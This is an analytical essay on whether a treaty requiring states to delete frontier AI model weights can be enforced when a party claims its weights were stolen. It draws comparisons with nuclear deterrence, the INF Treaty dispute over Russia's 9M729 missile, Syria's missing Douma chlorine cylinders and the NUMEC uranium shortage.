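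Levi (2008), in *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism*, thought that even perfect tracing of nuclear material would almost never show with certainty whether a state's leaders had authorised a transfer. A threat to punish only intentional transfers would therefore leave a "large loophole". He advised treating authorised and unauthorised transfers alike for North Korea, whose leaders he thought might sell a weapon. He advised ruling out retaliation against Russia and Pakistan. Their leaders had no meaningful reason to arm terrorists, so the threat would deter nothing and would discourage them from cooperating on security.

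Levi distinguishes cases by whether the suspect would want to do what it is accused of. A powerful AI model is useful to the state that keeps it, whereas Russia had nothing to gain from a terrorist getting a bomb. In that respect a deletion clause resembles his North Korean case, and there is more reason to punish a state for the result.

### Where the comparison with cartels fails

The firms in Green and Porter's model see a new price in every period and know how demand varies, while a treaty body might see one surfaced copy in a decade. It would have no reliable estimate of the theft rate, and raising that rate from 1 to 30 percent is enough to turn a probable violator into a probable victim. Firms can also tolerate an undeserved price war because they can expect many profitable periods afterwards, but a state that receives a severe penalty for a violation it didn't commit may leave the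 treaty.

A copy of a known model points to its developer, unlike a low price, which makes the whole cartel suffer because it doesn't reveal who cheated. Lieber and Press (2013) argue in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* that tracing a nuclear terrorist attack to its sponsor would not be difficult, because few countries sponsor terrorists and only one of those, Pakistan, has nuclear weapons or enough material for one. The small number of treaty parties likewise makes it easier to tell whose model was copied, but it doesn't help investigators decide whether the owner kept the model or lost it.

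Having few parties makes violations harder to punish. If the treaty rests on the United States and China, the obvious penalty against either is to suspend the treaty, which punishes everyone. Military threats might not be believable. Levi considered it implausible that the United States would attack Russia even after terrorists had used Russian nuclear material.

Carrying out the penalty is also harder than in a cartel. Once a price war begins, each firm does best by raising its output, because the others are raising theirs. But the states that punish A would harm themselves too, while believing that A was probably innocent. Baliga and colleagues model this reluctance by making retaliation hurt the defender more when it hits the wrong party. They find that the defender deters attacks better if it commits to a policy in advance, but that the best policy may call for less retaliation after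 especially ambiguous attacks. This is a reason not to set one fixed penalty for every surfaced copy.

They also recount a mistaken attribution from 1998, when the US Defense Department found intruders, apparently in Abu Dhabi, taking sensitive data from military networks. The department suspected Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

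The most serious difference is that a price war ends, and the firms can then restore their agreement and their profits. A model that has surfaced may keep spreading whatever happens to A. If the others punish A by resuming their own training, they may create more dangerous models, whose deletion nobody could verify either. Only penalties that can later be lifted, such as extra inspections or the temporary surrender of chips, resemble the cartel's method. Even these can't undo the harm from the first copy, so the threat of punishment has to prevent the first violation.

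Green and Porter's model therefore gives a good reason not to make every penalty depend on proof of cheating, but much weaker support for a harsh, automatic penalty whenever a copy is found.

### Claims made before and after a copy surfaces

Party A claimed theft only when it needed an explanation. If it had reported the theft the previous December, a month before the declaration and long before anyone found the model, the claim would deserve more attention. Nobody was accusing A then, so it would have been admitting an embarrassing failure for no immediate benefit. Investigators could have examined the logs while they were fresh. A would also have committed itself to a date and a method, so it couldn't have changed its story later to fit the copy that was found.

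An early claim can still be false. A party that intends to keep its model could report an invented theft in case its copy is later found, and if reporting had no downside, every cheating party would do so. The report is useful evidence only if making it is harder for a cheating party than for a real victim. Searching the reporting party's facilities would create that difference, because a party with a hidden copy has more to fear from inspectors than a real victim does.

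The absence of an early claim is harder to interpret, because a real victim may have missed the theft or kept quiet. Levi expected the threat of punishment to cause such silence. Leaders who discovered that nuclear material was missing could escape retaliation only if nobody traced the loss to them, and reporting it would remove that chance. He wanted the United States to promise that states would suffer no consequences for reporting a theft.

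A state whose weights were stolen would face a similar gamble. In the example, a stolen copy has an 80 percent chance of never surfacing, so a state that expects punishment for any loss might well stay silent. If the copy did surface, the state's true account of the theft would come too late for anyone to believe. A penalty for every surfaced copy, whether or not the state had reported the theft, would give it no reason to report sooner.

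Levi also considered punishing states specifically for failing to report a theft, but rejected the idea, partly because outsiders would struggle to establish whether capable officials had known about the theft in time. This would be harder with weights, because stealing a copy leaves the original file in place. Party A could say it discovered the theft only when the copy surfaced, and an honest victim might have to say the same.

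## A party deletes its model while the thief keeps one

Party A kept a copy and blamed a thief. Suppose that another state, Party B, plans to obey the same deletion clause. Three months before the deadline, B's security staff find signs that someone has copied the weights, and they suspect a rival that has also signed the treaty. If B deletes its model on time, the rival may be the only state that still has it. B must decide whether to destroy its copies and whether to tell anyone about the theft.

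### When deletion pays

B can weigh the penalty it risks by keeping a copy against what the copy is worth. It has to estimate six things:

- p, the chance that others detect a retained copy
- e, the chance that the treaty body then accepts the excuse that a thief took it
- F, the penalty if the treaty body rejects the excuse
- q, the chance that the rival holds a stolen copy
- L, what B loses if the rival has a copy and B has none
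- G, what B gains from holding the only copy

(In the cartel calculation L stood for the penalty. From here on the penalty is F.)

B pays the penalty only if others detect its copy and the treaty body rejects its excuse, so the expected cost of keeping one is p(1 − e)F. The benefit depends on the rival. If the rival has the model, B's copy spares it the loss L, and if the rival doesn't, B gains G. Deletion therefore pays when

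p(1 − e)F > qL + (1 − q)G.

Nobody has measured these quantities, but suppose for illustration that F is 200, L is 100 and G is 40. If there is no chance of theft and the treaty body accepts no excuses, deletion is the better choice for B once the chance of detection exceeds 40/200, or 20 percent. If the rival has an even chance of holding a copy, B's expected benefit from keeping its own copy rises to 70, and the chance of detection must exceed 35 percent. If the treaty body also accepts half of all theft excuses, the expected penalty halves and the required chance of detection doubles to 70 percent.

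| Chance that the rival has a copy | Detection chance needed if no excuse succeeds | Detection chance needed if half succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 40% |
| 50% | 35% | 70% |
| 100% | 50% | 100% |

In the bottom right cell, B would break even by deleting only if it were certain to be caught otherwise. If the other parties are willing to impose a bigger penalty, doubling F to 400 brings the 70 percent threshold back down to 35 percent.

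The formula treats q and e as separate, but they probably rise together, because weak security makes it easier for a rival to steal a model and also makes a theft excuse more believable. An even chance of theft is a guess, but a plausible one for a model that a rival state badly wants. The ratings that Daily Sabah relayed put the leading American developers below the level needed to stop state hackers, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that security against the most capable states could take many years to build.

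B also knows more about q than the other parties do. Suppose B has read its own logs and puts q at 90 percent, while the others, having heard nothing, put it at 10 percent. If no excuses are accepted, the others would think a 23 percent chance of detection is enough to keep B honest, when it would actually take 47 percent. Inspectors who plan for an ordinary party will therefore do too little to deter one that knows it has been robbed.

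The formula also overstates the appeal of deletion, because it assumes that B risks no penalty if it complies. The treaty body may blame B if the rival's copy surfaces. If stolen copies surface one time in five, as in Party A's case, and the rival has an even chance of holding one, B faces a 10 percent chance of an accusation even after deleting everything. B is deterred only by how much keeping a copy raises that chance. To deter B, the chance of an accusation after cheating must therefore reach 45 percent instead of 35, or 80 percent instead of 70 if half of all excuses succeed.

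### Whether a theft makes cheating more tempting

The right-hand side of the formula equals G + q(L − G), so a higher chance of theft raises the temptation to keep a copy only if L is greater than G. In the example, L exceeds G by 60, so every ten points on q add three points to the detection chance needed when no excuse succeeds. If L were only 20, an even chance of theft would lower the required chance from 20 percent to 15 percent. In that case, B would want the copy mainly to be the only holder, and a theft would prevent that.

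Whether L or G is greater depends on the model and on the thief. If a model's main danger is its skill at hacking, a state with its own copy can search its own systems for flaws an attacker would find and repair them first, while a state without one has to wait for the attack. Being the only holder is worth much less to a state that doesn't intend to attack anyone, so for that state L is well above G.

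L is also large if B was ahead before the theft. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, warns that adversaries who stole weights could erase years of technological advantage, worsen the race between states, and strip out a model's safeguards. That warning concerns ordinary competition, in which the victim still has its model and the theft roughly levels the two sides. If the victim then deleted its model, it would fall behind the thief.

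A sole holder of a model that can automate AI research could use it to build a lead that nobody else could close. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers agreements enforced partly by devices built into AI chips. It offers a simple way to predict when states would abandon such an agreement, based mainly on how much the first defector would improve its chance of winning the AI race. The paper argues that an agreement based on verification is likely to be more stable than the risk of sudden exit might suggest, because a defector would struggle to build a large lead. A deletion treaty could be less stable, because a party that kept its model would start well ahead once the others had destroyed theirs, and its advantage would grow as more of them complied.

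The thief's plans matter as well. If criminals took the weights and put them on a download site, B could download the model like everyone else, and its loss would be short-lived. L is greatest when a rival state keeps the stolen copy to itself, and greater still if that state is outside the treaty and has large clusters that no inspector watches. Even then B might recover only part of the loss by keeping a copy, because B would have to run it in secret on a few chips. If a hidden copy made up for half of L in the example, its value against the rival would be 50, barely more than G. (Escrow would attack L more directly, since B could hope to get its model back.)

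Theft doesn't always undermine a deletion clause. The danger arises when B needs the model mainly for its own protection and the thief is a state that can use it freely. That kind of thief's copy is also the least likely to be discovered.

### Why a party might accuse its rival

B could keep to the treaty and publicly accuse the rival of holding a stolen copy. If B is right, it may want inspectors to search the rival's data centres, or the other parties to postpone the deadline until the rival has deleted its copy too. The accusation would also put B's account on record before any copy surfaces.

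B may honestly report a theft and be wrong about who did it or whether it happened. B might learn from its logs that someone copied the weights but not who, and it would naturally suspect the state it fears most. In July 2026, Hugging Face had thousands of recorded actions to study and didn't guess that the intruder came from an OpenAI test. B might also suspect theft because a rival's newest model behaves very much like its own, when the rival had only trained that model on answers from B's model.

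Other accusations serve the accuser. A party that has kept a copy can present the violation as self-defence by saying it did so because the rival has one. The formula suggests that, if L exceeds G, B's decision to keep a copy will look more reasonable to the other parties the more likely they think it is that the rival has the model. A party that simply wants to leave the treaty can use the same accusation to blame the other side for the treaty's collapse.

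A rival that stole B's model could also accuse B of breaking the treaty. It could put its copy on a server in a third country, wait for investigators to find it, and then blame B. If the treaty punished B for any copy that surfaced, B would be punished for the copy the rival stole. The sources on theft and attribution don't discuss this move, but it would take little effort for a state that already has the weights, and it is a further argument against automatic penalties.

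In a policy essay that argues for keeping America's lead in AI, Anthropic says Chinese models nearly match American ones partly because of "large-scale distillation attacks". Anthropic has a commercial interest in making this charge, but it may still be true. A treaty body hearing a similar charge from B would have to judge it by the evidence.

### Why a real victim may say nothing

States are often reluctant to show that evidence. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, a 2019 article on nuclear intelligence, the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson write that states often want to reveal what they know about another state's violations but hold back for fear of exposing their sources and methods.

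B faces a severe form of this. Suppose an agent inside the rival's laboratory has seen the model running and told B. If B describes what the agent saw, the rival may work out who the agent is, but if B gives no details, others have little reason to believe its claim.

B has a second reason to stay silent. Unlike a state reporting someone else's secret reactor, B would be reporting a violation that began with its own failure. Other hackers could learn where B is weak from an account of how the thieves got in. Reporting the theft might embarrass the government at home, and it would invite inspectors into B's own facilities. B may also fear punishment, which Levi worries would lead victims of nuclear theft to hide it.

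Carnegie and Carson's solution is an international body that can receive, analyse and act on secret information without making it public. Their example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Drawing on new data about intelligence disclosures and on all known cases of nuclear proliferation, they found that when the IAEA became better able to protect intelligence, its members shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. However, states with good intelligence gained quiet influence over the agency, and the secrecy clashed with the openness that people expect of such bodies. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment similarly argues in *International Verification and Intelligence* (2014) that sharing intelligence is risky for spy agencies and inspectors, but that verification can't work well without it.

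Copying the IAEA's arrangement faces two obstacles. First, inspectors who get a tip about a secret nuclear plant can visit the building and see for themselves, so they no longer need the informant's secret. If the tip is about stolen weights, the suspect can wipe the server before they arrive. Second, in the MIRI draft, the United States and China both sit on the council that would have to agree to an inspection. If either had stolen the other's weights, the victim would be handing its secret to a body that the thief helps to run.

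Keeping quiet about a violation may also protect the treaty. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that exposing violations can weaken international rules, contrary to the usual belief. Exposure tells other states that cheating is more common than they thought and makes the cheater look more threatening, and either effect can lead them to break the rules themselves. Their 2014 conference slides, *Spotlight*, predict that an informed state will publicise a violation unless publicity won't make the violator comply and other states are likely to respond with violations of their own. If both conditions hold, the informed state will obscure what it knows. Carnegie and Carson planned to test this against 13 nuclear programmes that American intelligence had detected before the governments running them openly demonstrated a capability.

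A stolen model could easily meet both conditions. The rival may refuse to give up its copy, and even if it agreed, nobody could verify that it had. The news would also raise every other party's estimate of how many stolen copies exist. In the numerical example, raising that estimate from zero to one half increases the detection chance needed for each of them from 20 to 35 percent. B might therefore do the treaty more good by saying nothing, at least in public. But this argument depends on the informed party wanting to save the treaty, and a government that had just lost its best model might not.

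Accusations are also harder to interpret when victims often stay silent. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 30 percent chance the rival has stolen B's model, and that B would speak up in 40 percent of cases if it had and would accuse the rival wrongly or dishonestly in 10 percent of cases if it hadn't. An accusation then raises the probability of theft from 30 to 63 percent, while silence lowers it only to 22 percent. If a trusted confidential channel led B to speak up in 80 percent of real thefts, an accusation would raise the probability to 77 percent and silence would lower it to 9 percent. In this example, most of the channel's benefit comes from the cases in which B says nothing. As long as victims have good reasons to stay quiet, the treaty body learns little from a year without complaints.

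### The dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile

The United States faced the disclosure dilemma for years in the dispute that ended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), a Congressional Research Service report, gives the fullest public chronology. It cites press reports that American officials noticed worrying Russian activity as early as 2008. They raised the matter with Russia in 2013, and in July 2014 the State Department publicly declared that Russia had violated the treaty by testing a banned cruise missile.

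The declaration didn't identify the missile or cite any evidence, so outsiders tried to work out which one it meant. An article from the Arms Control Association discussed the R-500 missile, but a diplomatic source told the magazine that, according to the United States, the R-500 was not the focus of the allegation. An official of the National Security Council staff first named the missile as the 9M729 in late November 2017, more than three years after the accusation. He gave no details, according to an earlier edition of the briefing, Congressional Research Service (2017). Until then Russia had not acknowledged that any such missile existed. Afterwards it accepted that the 9M729 existed but denied that it could fly far enough to break the treaty.

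A year later the director of national intelligence, Daniel Coats, explained the American case. Russia had tested the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for a missile meant for ships or aircraft. It had then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each test looked permissible on its own, and only someone who knew that both involved the same missile could see the violation. To show how it knew this, the United States would presumably have had to reveal how it watched the tests.

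The United States had told Russia more than it told the public. By its own account, it had given the Russians the names of companies that built the missile and the coordinates of the tests. So Russia could see much of the evidence, while allies' citizens and independent experts had to choose between two governments' statements. The treaty's commission for such disputes met in 2016 and 2017 but settled nothing.

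In January 2019 Russia offered to display the missile and demonstrate that it couldn't reach the forbidden range. In return, it wanted the United States to show that its launchers in Romania, which Russia also considered a violation, couldn't fire banned missiles. The United States refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile, because inspecting it would not confirm how far it could fly. Russia displayed it anyway to foreign military attachés and the press, but no American or NATO officials came. A party suspected of keeping a model could put on a similar display by opening an empty data centre, which would be equally poor evidence that no copies existed elsewhere.

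In October 2018, President Trump announced that the United States would leave the INF Treaty. He cited Russia's violation, but also China, which had never joined the treaty and was building missiles of the kind it banned. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019. Less than two years earlier, a senior official in the same administration had accused Russia of the same violation while calling the treaty "a pillar of international security and stability". The violation gave the United States grounds for leaving, but it doesn't fully explain the decision, since China's missiles would have been a reason to leave even if Russia had complied.

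Later evidence supports the accusation. *Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse*, in The Straits Times, reports that Reuters obtained pictures of debris from Russian strikes on Ukraine. Some of the debris was marked 9M729, and two sets of specialists thought it probably came from that missile. Ukrainian prosecutors said that one of the missiles flew more than 1,200 kilometres in October 2025. Reuters couldn't verify where or when the photographs were taken, and the range claim comes from a country at war with Russia. A flight in 2025 also can't prove what the missile could do in 2014. Still, a range of more than twice the limit is hard to reconcile with Russia's claim of less than 480 kilometres.

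The case is discouraging for a deletion treaty. The accuser was a superpower with extensive intelligence, and it was probably right. Even so, eleven years passed between the first suspicions and the end of the missile treaty, and Russia never admitted a violation. A missile also has to fly, and its wreckage carries serial numbers, whereas a rival can run stolen weights inside a closed data centre without leaving comparable evidence.

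### The stolen model in *AI 2027*

No state has publicly bargained over a stolen frontier model, but forecasters have imagined what might follow a theft. *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese competitor, DeepCent. In February 2027, Chinese intelligence steals the weights of OpenBrain's model Agent-2. The thieves use an insider's credentials to take about 4 percent of the file from each of some 25 servers, and finish in under two hours. A monitoring system detects the transfer and the company tells the White House, so the American government knows almost at once who did it.

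The president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little immediate damage, and puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team, but doesn't demand the model. By August DeepCent has trained the stolen model further and is using it, at about half OpenBrain's pace because DeepCent has fewer chips. China now wants an arms control treaty because it fears losing the race, but its approaches to American diplomats "lead nowhere".

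The story then divides into two endings. In one, China offers unprecedented concessions for a pause, and the Americans refuse because they are winning. In the other, the two governments discuss a pause, a joint project and an international inspectorate, but choose none of them. According to *AI 2027*, the obstacle is political, because neither side trusts the technical mechanisms to guarantee the other's honesty. Both endings eventually lead to a deal to replace the two countries' AI systems and the chips or software that run them. None of these negotiations depends on the stolen Agent-2.

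The omission makes sense within the plot. OpenBrain has Agent-3 the month after the theft and Agent-4 by September, so Agent-2 is soon not worth a diplomatic quarrel. In the formula, L shrinks every month because the victim keeps building better models. Under a deletion treaty that also halts training, L would stop shrinking, because the stolen copy would remain one of the most capable models in the world for as long as the halt lasted and the victim couldn't build a better one. B therefore has more reason than OpenBrain to make the rival's copy the first item in any talks.

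*AI 2027* is a story that its authors present as one plausible path, with growing uncertainty after 2026. It is evidence of what some informed forecasters expect, and they evidently consider theft a natural part of the race. In a later AI Futures Project scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, China again steals Agent-2, in an operation that is successful but "not subtle".

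In the second ending, the two AI systems that negotiate the deal rely on most chips in both countries running only models that the treaty permits, so that anyone who defects faces overwhelming opposition. They don't try to find every chip. A similar arrangement would affect B's choice by lowering both L and G, because a hidden copy, whether stolen or retained, would have few places to run. But the new chips would have to be in place before the deletion deadline, and in the story replacing the old ones takes several months even with superhuman help.

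## Syria's missing chlorine cylinders, 2018 to 2021

No state has yet had to account for a missing AI model under a treaty, but in 2021 Syria had to explain what had happened to two gas cylinders that international inspectors wanted as evidence about a chemical attack. Syria said Israeli missiles had destroyed them. The missile attack probably happened, but it is much less clear whether the cylinders were there at the time.

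The inspectors worked for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that checks whether states obey the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined the convention in 2013 under threat of airstrikes, after a nerve agent attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. It then had to declare its whole chemical arsenal and destroy it under the OPCW's supervision.

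### From the Douma attack to Syria's notice

On the evening of 7 April 2018, during a government offensive against the rebel-held city of Douma, chlorine gas filled an apartment building. The OPCW (2023) counted 43 named dead. One yellow industrial cylinder lay on the building's roof, and another had broken through the roof of an empty apartment nearby. Syria and Russia said that rebels and rescue workers had staged the scene, perhaps by placing the cylinders there by hand. Dents and tears in the metal could help show whether the cylinders had fallen from the air.

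OPCW staff collected samples at both places between 21 and 25 April. On 3 May Syria told the organisation that it had moved the cylinders to a "secure location" while it investigated who had used them. Inspectors could examine the cylinders but not take them out of the country. According to *Syria tells OPCW that Israel has destroyed the Douma cylinders* (2021), an article on journalist Brian Whitaker's website Al-Bab, which covers the Middle East, the two sides agreed to keep the cylinders in sealed containers. The OPCW told Syria not to open, move or alter the containers without its written consent.

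In November 2020 an inspection team arrived with orders to bring the cylinders to The Hague. Syria refused again, according to the OPCW's July 2021 monthly report, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme*. Inspectors did not examine the cylinders again.

On 9 July 2021 Syria notified the OPCW of an 8 June attack on a military site and listed the two cylinders among the losses. Al-Bab gives the site as al-Nasiriyah 1 and the time as 23:40. But inspectors had last seen the cylinders at a different site, about 60 kilometres away, and Syria had never mentioned moving them.

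### Which parts of the claim others could check

Syria had named particular objects, a place and a time. The OPCW had its own record of which cylinders they were, where it had last inspected them and what it had told Syria to do with them. So outsiders could test each part of the claim.

There is little doubt that an attack took place, but some doubt about who carried it out. Syrian government media reported Israeli strikes shortly before midnight on 8 June, without giving exact locations. Satellite images show that the Nasiriyah site was damaged between 6 and 9 June, according to Al-Bab's *Did Israeli bombing destroy evidence of chemical weapons in Syria?*. The same article cites a Washington Post story, based on unnamed intelligence sources, that Israel had bombed Syrian chemical facilities because it feared Syria was rebuilding its weapons programme. *Chlorine Cylinders Destroyed by Air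 Strike in Syria* (Masterson and Quinn, 2021) reports that Israel denied involvement.

Syria's word is the only evidence that the cylinders were at Nasiriyah. The OPCW's record couldn't settle whether they were, but it kept Syria from claiming that they had been there all along. Syria could therefore blame the missiles only by admitting that it had moved the cylinders without permission.

Syria's claim that the cylinders were destroyed could also be tested. A missile might tear a steel cylinder apart, but it should leave fragments, which inspectors could have compared with what they had seen when they examined both cylinders earlier. On 15 July the OPCW asked Syria to explain the move and to gather, preserve and document whatever remained. Syria had not responded by 22 September, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2021). In October, Al-Bab's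 *Syria falls silent over claim that Israel destroyed evidence* (2021) reported that Syria had also ignored two follow-up letters.

### What the OPCW could conclude

The OPCW could conclude that Syria had, by its own account, moved important evidence against instructions. It could not establish whether the cylinders were at Nasiriyah on 8 June, whether the strike destroyed them, or whether they still existed. Several explanations fit the evidence. Syria may have moved the cylinders for some ordinary reason and lost them to the strike by chance. It may have got rid of them itself and used a real strike as cover, or put them at a site it expected Israel to bomb. It may even have kept them and wanted the inspectors to stop asking.

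Bad luck looks like the weakest of these explanations, though nobody has ruled it out. It requires Syria to have moved two closely watched objects, for no stated reason, to a site that missiles then hit, all within seven months of refusing to hand them over. In 2019, according to Al-Bab, inspectors had already noticed that remains of destroyed munitions and equipment were missing, though Syria had agreed to keep them for further investigation. A military official later told the inspectors he had sent the remains to a smelting company, which melted them down.

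The strike may also have removed other evidence. Nasiriyah housed a former chemical weapons production facility that Syria had declared but said it had never used. The OPCW had found evidence that cast doubt on Syria's claim of non-use and had recently opened an inquiry. Losing the site was convenient for Syria, but that doesn't make the strike suspicious, since Israel would have wanted to bomb a chemical weapons facility.

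The OPCW had little left to threaten Syria with. Its members had already suspended several of Syria's rights in April 2021, partly because Syria had missed a 90-day deadline to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the gaps in its declaration. A state that has already received the main penalty has less to lose by obstructing the next investigation. After suspending a party for one violation, a treaty body may therefore find it harder to get honest answers about a missing model.

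The loss of the cylinders did not stop the investigation. In January 2023 the OPCW's investigators concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders. They wrote that the cylinders' destruction, for which they cited only Syria's notice, had prevented further analysis. But they still had the samples from April 2018, and they drew on 66 witness statements, test drops of similar cylinders and almost 80,000 simulated trajectories. They also investigated the theory that the attack was staged, but could not obtain any concrete information to support it.

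"Reasonable grounds" is the usual standard for international fact-finding and is lower than a criminal court's. The team had no authority to make a final finding that Syria had broken the convention, but it could answer the main question without determining what had happened to the cylinders.

### Syria's silence and Russia's defence

Syria had said in 2018 that it was storing the cylinders for its own investigation. The OPCW repeatedly asked for the results but never received them. In December 2021, the OPCW invited Syria to provide any concrete information about Douma and offered to meet at a place of Syria's choosing. Syria had not replied more than a year later.

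Russia defended Syria at a meeting of the UN Security Council by turning attention to the attacker. Its representative complained that Western states were carefully avoiding the subject of the air strike, according to a UN summary. He asked the Council to consider who stood to benefit from getting rid of such important evidence, and Syria's delegate echoed him. The British government took the opposite view in *Urging Syria to cooperate fully with the OPCW*, which referred to the "alleged destruction" of the cylinders while listing evidence of Syria's non-compliance.

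Russia's question is reasonable. If the cylinders had shown that rebels staged the attack, Syria would have lost its best evidence and its enemies would have gained. But Syria had twice refused to let the OPCW take the cylinders to a laboratory, though perhaps only because it distrusted the laboratory. An enemy who wanted to destroy the cylinders would also have needed to know that Syria had moved them, which even the OPCW didn't know. The reported Israeli motive was unrelated to Douma.

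When the OPCW asked Russia in January 2022 for information about where the Douma weapons came from, Russia supplied no evidence and answered that the decision to set up the investigation had exceeded the organisation's powers. Under a deletion treaty, an accused party's ally could likewise argue that the thief is the real offender and that the investigators have no mandate, but neither argument would help establish whether the accused had kept a copy of the weights.

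### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. In an April report, the OPCW (2025) described the change as an opportunity to clarify the full extent of the chemical weapons programme. Inspectors have visited more than 20 sites since March 2025, many of which the old government had kept closed, according to Military Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026).

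The main discovery came in May 2026, when inspectors found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets (Associated Press, *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). Some of the bombs were of the type used in two attacks in 2017, and the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta in 2013. Syria then added a production facility, two storage sites and a chemical used in making nerve agents to its declaration, according to the Syrian state news agency (Hammoud, *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*, 2026). In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 bombs. In early November its staff identified what they believe to be more equipment for making or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026).

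More may turn up, because Syria declared 26 locations in 2013 and the OPCW now has information about more than 100 others that may be connected with the programme. Russia's delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame for the finds, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The new Syrian government has reason to blame its predecessor, but the inspectors examined the weapons themselves.

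The discoveries announced from May to November 2026 concern bombs, rockets, chemicals, equipment and documents, and they don't settle what happened to the cylinders. They show that the government which blamed Israel had given inspectors a false account of its arsenal, so its unsupported word about the cylinders deserves less trust than it did in 2021. It could still have lost the two cylinders in an air strike. The new government has handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, which may contain better evidence. An order to move the cylinders, with a date and a reason, would help a great deal, and so would fragments from Nasiriyah.

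The finds matter more for the problem of retained copies. By 2021 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared, and states had destroyed all the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014. Syria still had undeclared weapons. Inspectors had suspected this for years and refused to accept the declaration as complete, but they found the hidden bombs only after the government fell. A party to a deletion treaty could likewise erase every declared copy of a model in front of witnesses and keep an undeclared one. Unlike bombs, a copied file doesn't need a storage site that a defector or a satellite might reveal.

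### How a missing file would differ

A theft claim differs from Syria's claim because Syria said an attack had left it without the cylinders, while a developer whose model is stolen still has its own copy. A closer parallel is a developer that says hackers destroyed the evidence. Suppose a deleted model surfaces abroad, investigators ask the developer for its access logs, and the developer says the thieves wiped them. An internet provider's records might confirm the intrusion, much as satellite images confirmed the damage at Nasiriyah. That would show that the thieves could have wiped the logs, but the developer could also have wiped them afterward and blamed the thieves.

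The OPCW caught the 60-kilometre discrepancy in Syria's account because a cylinder can be in only one place at a time. A record of a file's location could not disprove a similar claim about weights, which can be in thousands of places at once. If a party said that an air strike had destroyed the data centre with its last copy, inspectors could visit the ruins and confirm every detail of the strike without learning whether copies existed elsewhere.

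A treaty could recreate some conditions of the Syrian case by keeping the weights on a numbered drive in a sealed container, with a standing order not to move it. If the drive then went missing, its owner would have to explain a breach of that order, as Syria had to. As with any escrow, though, an intact seal would account for only that one copy.

Syria had custody of the cylinders throughout, so the OPCW's instruction could not physically stop anyone from moving them. The samples taken in 2018 survived because the OPCW held them. Likewise, if the treaty body stored measurements of the weights outside the developer's control, they would survive an air strike, a hack or a suspiciously timed fire at the developer's site, and investigators could use them to identify the model if it surfaced.

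## Uranium missing from the Apollo plant, and how nuclear inspectors treat losses

The OPCW knew which two cylinders Syria had to account for. American officials had a vaguer problem in 1965, when a plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, turned out to have less bomb-grade uranium than its books showed. Some officials thought the plant had wasted it and others suspected that somebody had sent it to Israel for nuclear weapons, but nobody has settled the question.

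### The 1965 inventory

The chemist Zalman Shapiro founded the plant's owner, the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC), in 1957 to make reactor fuel. Much of its work used highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent uranium-235 by isotope. At around 90 percent, it can also fuel a bomb. The uranium belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the government agency that promoted and regulated nuclear power.

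The AEC required little of such companies. According to Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (1967), the AEC decided in 1955 that a prudent business would look after material it had to pay for if lost, and that criminal penalties would deter theft. AEC staff criticised NUMEC's records from their first survey, in 1960, onwards. In 1962 they found that the company hadn't taken an inventory for 14 months and couldn't tell which part of the plant was losing uranium.

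The shortage emerged when NUMEC had to close a large contract for a nuclear rocket engine. It had received about 1,013 kilograms of uranium-235 and delivered about 713 as finished product, so it owed the AEC 300. A count in April 1965 came up 53 kilograms short. NUMEC objected that the count left out about 700 used filters containing uranium. It later dug up pits where it had buried waste, but recovered only about 7 kilograms from them.

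In November the AEC tried to account for all the uranium the plant had received since it opened. It put the total loss at 178 kilograms of uranium-235, about 1.2 percent of what the plant had received. Known causes, such as discharges into sewers and chimneys, could explain 84.2 kilograms, which left 93.8 kilograms unexplained.

NUMEC eventually paid about $929,000 for a final shortage of 67 kilograms of uranium on the rocket contract. It owed the money regardless of what had happened to the uranium, much as a treaty might punish a party for any copy of its model weights that surfaced. But the charge covered only the price of the uranium, which would not deter a government that wanted a bomb.

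The shortage grew from 269 kilograms for the years before 1968 to 345 for the plant's whole life, according to *Highly Enriched Uranium*, the US Energy Department's history of its stocks. In a 1982 letter, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's role as regulator, said it expected 337 kilograms to stay missing. It reached that figure by taking a shortage of 463 kilograms and subtracting 95 that workers had recovered while dismantling the plant and another 31 in the walls and floors.

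### Why a shortage doesn't reveal its cause

Nuclear plants keep track of their material with a simple balance:

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

NUMEC started with no uranium. By the end of 1966 it had received about 21,750 kilograms of uranium-235, shipped 19,865 and still held 1,625, which leaves a gap of 260 kilograms. Accountants then subtract losses with a known cause from that gap, and the remainder is unaccounted for.

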